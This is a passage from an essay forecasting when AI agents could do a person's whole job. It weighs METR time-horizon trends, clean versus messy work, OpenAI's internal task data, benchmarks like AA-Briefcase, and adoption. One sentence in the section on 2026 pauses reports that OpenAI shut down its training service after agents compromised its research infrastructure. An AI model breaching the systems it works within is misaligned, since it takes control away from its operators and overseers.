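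However, even a reliable trend only forecasts the quantity it measures, which may not be the one people care about. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) makes this criticism of *AI 2027*, which extrapolated METR's horizons to predict superhuman coders. Training a small model is very different from coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear way to tell whether they have succeeded. The article therefore lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI has automated each one. Forecasters could extrapolate the trend in the share of tasks automated, which is closer to what they want to know, although the ratings are subjective.

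Opinions have been less steady than the measurements. Wiblin (2026) recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. Wiblin also recorded a video on why experts had pushed their forecasts to later dates, but the experts were already changing their minds again by the time he published it. An expert's forecast may therefore depend partly on when it was made.

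### Clean and messy work

Wiblin considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Clean work has clear instructions and a result somebody can check, while messy work has ambiguous instructions and changing circumstances, and people may not agree on what success would look like. In July 2026, he said he was impressed by the year's progress but found the evidence less decisive than it first appears.

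The Argument, a magazine, argues that agents complete tasks while people pursue goals. It gives the example of a lawyer who is about to settle a dispute between siblings over a trust when the client decides to go to court. The lawyer has to change the whole plan while still serving the client's interests. The magazine also reports that no model exceeded 30 per cent on the messiest of METR's tasks, but it gives no date for this figure, which may describe much older models.

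In the weaker version of this argument, agents are worse at messy work but improve at it as fast as they do at clean work. If their time horizon on messy work is ten times shorter, it will reach one month 3.3 doublings later than on clean work, a delay of 13 to 23 months. In the stronger version, messy work differs in kind, and progress on it is slower or stops. Only the stronger version would delay the threshold by decades.

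OpenAI's internal data give some support to the weaker version. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. But the 46 per cent success rate suggests a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two and a half hours, about a sixth of METR's 16 hours. Reaching a horizon of a working month would take six more doublings, which would last until late 2028 if each took four months, or until spring 2030 if each took seven.

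OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those tasks could explain part of the improvement. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Much of the latter work is programming, so agents also have difficulty with work that doesn't depend on taste.

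Other evidence favours the stronger version. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, simulates projects lasting several weeks, with information scattered across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 got the best results in June 2026 but met every requirement on only 3 per cent of the tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details found only by combining several sources, and a manager would find those mistakes harder to notice.

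Newer models aren't always better at working out what people want. In November 2026, thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he says that most of the feedback was also negative.

For work that someone can eventually check, this evidence fits a delay in AI's ability to do it better than a permanent barrier. In APEX-Agents, where agents have to pick out the relevant files from irrelevant ones, the best score more than doubled in seven months, though the tasks may have changed. No measurement is good enough to show a trend for work whose goals nobody can state clearly.

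### Tasks that nobody listed

Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when agents can do his three tasks, because he will move on to others. He gives the example of Epoch AI's podcast. If Claude became better at preparing questions, the staff would spend more effort on understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions. People may not discover such bottlenecks in their work until they reach them, so a forecast that treats a job as a list of known tasks will probably be too early.

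Even if a list included every task in a job, the forecast date for the whole job would be later than the dates for the individual tasks. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and there is an even chance that AI will be able to do each one by 2029. If the tasks were independent, the chance that AI could do all ten by then would be 0.1 per cent. Each task would need a 93 per cent chance for the chance of all ten to be even. The tasks aren't independent, because a better model can improve on all of them at once, so the real chance of AI doing all ten lies between 0.1 and 50 per cent. Similarly, Ho gives even odds that AI will be able to do his last task by around early 2029, so the date for even odds on all three tasks would be later.

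Epoch AI now uses agents for part of its basic chart-making, which its staff used to do. Hong and colleagues removed this task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI was still advertising for people in research, design and product development that month. The continued hiring fits Ho's argument, though a growing organisation might hire anyway.

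Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. So an agent can be worth more to a team than another colleague without being able to do that colleague's whole job.

The argument holds only while new bottlenecks keep appearing, and they may stop. Some researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. If an AI could learn unfamiliar work as quickly as a new employee, moving to a new task would protect someone's job for only a few weeks. Ho expects AI to do large parts of his current work between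 2027 and 2029, and expects his job to last "a handful more years" after that.

### Adoption and the pauses of 2026

Some people argue that companies will adopt agents slowly, however capable the agents become. The Argument gives the example of a doctor's office, where replacing the scheduler with AI would not make it any quicker to get permission to handle patients' records. This is a strong argument about employment, and the company data are consistent with it, but it isn't about when AI will be able to do the job.

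Adoption is much faster inside AI companies. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices, 62 per cent more than in September. That would come to $624,000 over a year of 260 working days, more than most researchers anywhere earn. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, but a company paying full price would need a large gain in output to justify the expense, even if the agents could replace an employee.

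AI labs and governments also held models back in 2026, which could delay the point at which AI can do a person's job. Help Net Security reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Training of its latest models intended for release stayed paused for two weeks. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Fortune (2026). One Useful Thing reports that government action temporarily cut off access to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6.

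These interruptions are short compared with the uncertainty in the extrapolation. A two-week pause would lengthen the 14-month forecast to about 14 and a half months, whereas changing the doubling time from four months to seven would add ten months. A long, coordinated slowdown would matter much more. If it stretched the doubling time to a year, progressing from 16-hour tasks to month-long tasks would take more than three years.

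### Observations that would separate the views

Longer tasks would help to settle the doubling time. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, a four-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 510 hours by December 2027, and a seven-month doubling time gives about 116 hours. Even a noisy measurement could distinguish these predictions, but METR's current tasks are too short to measure such long horizons.

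Researchers could test whether AI progresses differently on messy work by giving each new model a clean and a messy version of the same tasks. For example, an agent could write a report from a complete brief, then from a folder of contradictory emails and a client who changes her mind. If the ratio of the clean time horizon to the messy one stays constant as models improve, AI will still become able to do messy work, only later. If the ratio keeps growing, forecasts based on clean tasks will become increasingly misleading.

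Ho's three original tasks are worth repeating at the end of 2027 and in early 2029. If agents could do all three while Epoch AI still employed as many people to do similar work, his claim about bottlenecks would look right. If Epoch AI stopped replacing people who left, he would have underestimated how much of a job consists of known tasks. The staff would also need to record any new work they had taken on, because otherwise nobody could distinguish a bottleneck that had moved to other tasks from ordinary growth.

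The newsletter One Useful Thing describes an informal test in which its writer told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable 5.2 considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Finding customers and keeping them for a year would be much better evidence that Fable can run a business than the plan is, particularly if the writer recorded every time he stepped in and the customers weren't just readers of his newsletter.

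The most direct test would be to give an agent an ordinary job for a year and log every intervention and any work that colleagues took over. The employer would need to choose the job beforehand so that it could not report only the successes. A few dozen such trials in different occupations would be better evidence about the "do your job" threshold than another doubling of the time horizon.
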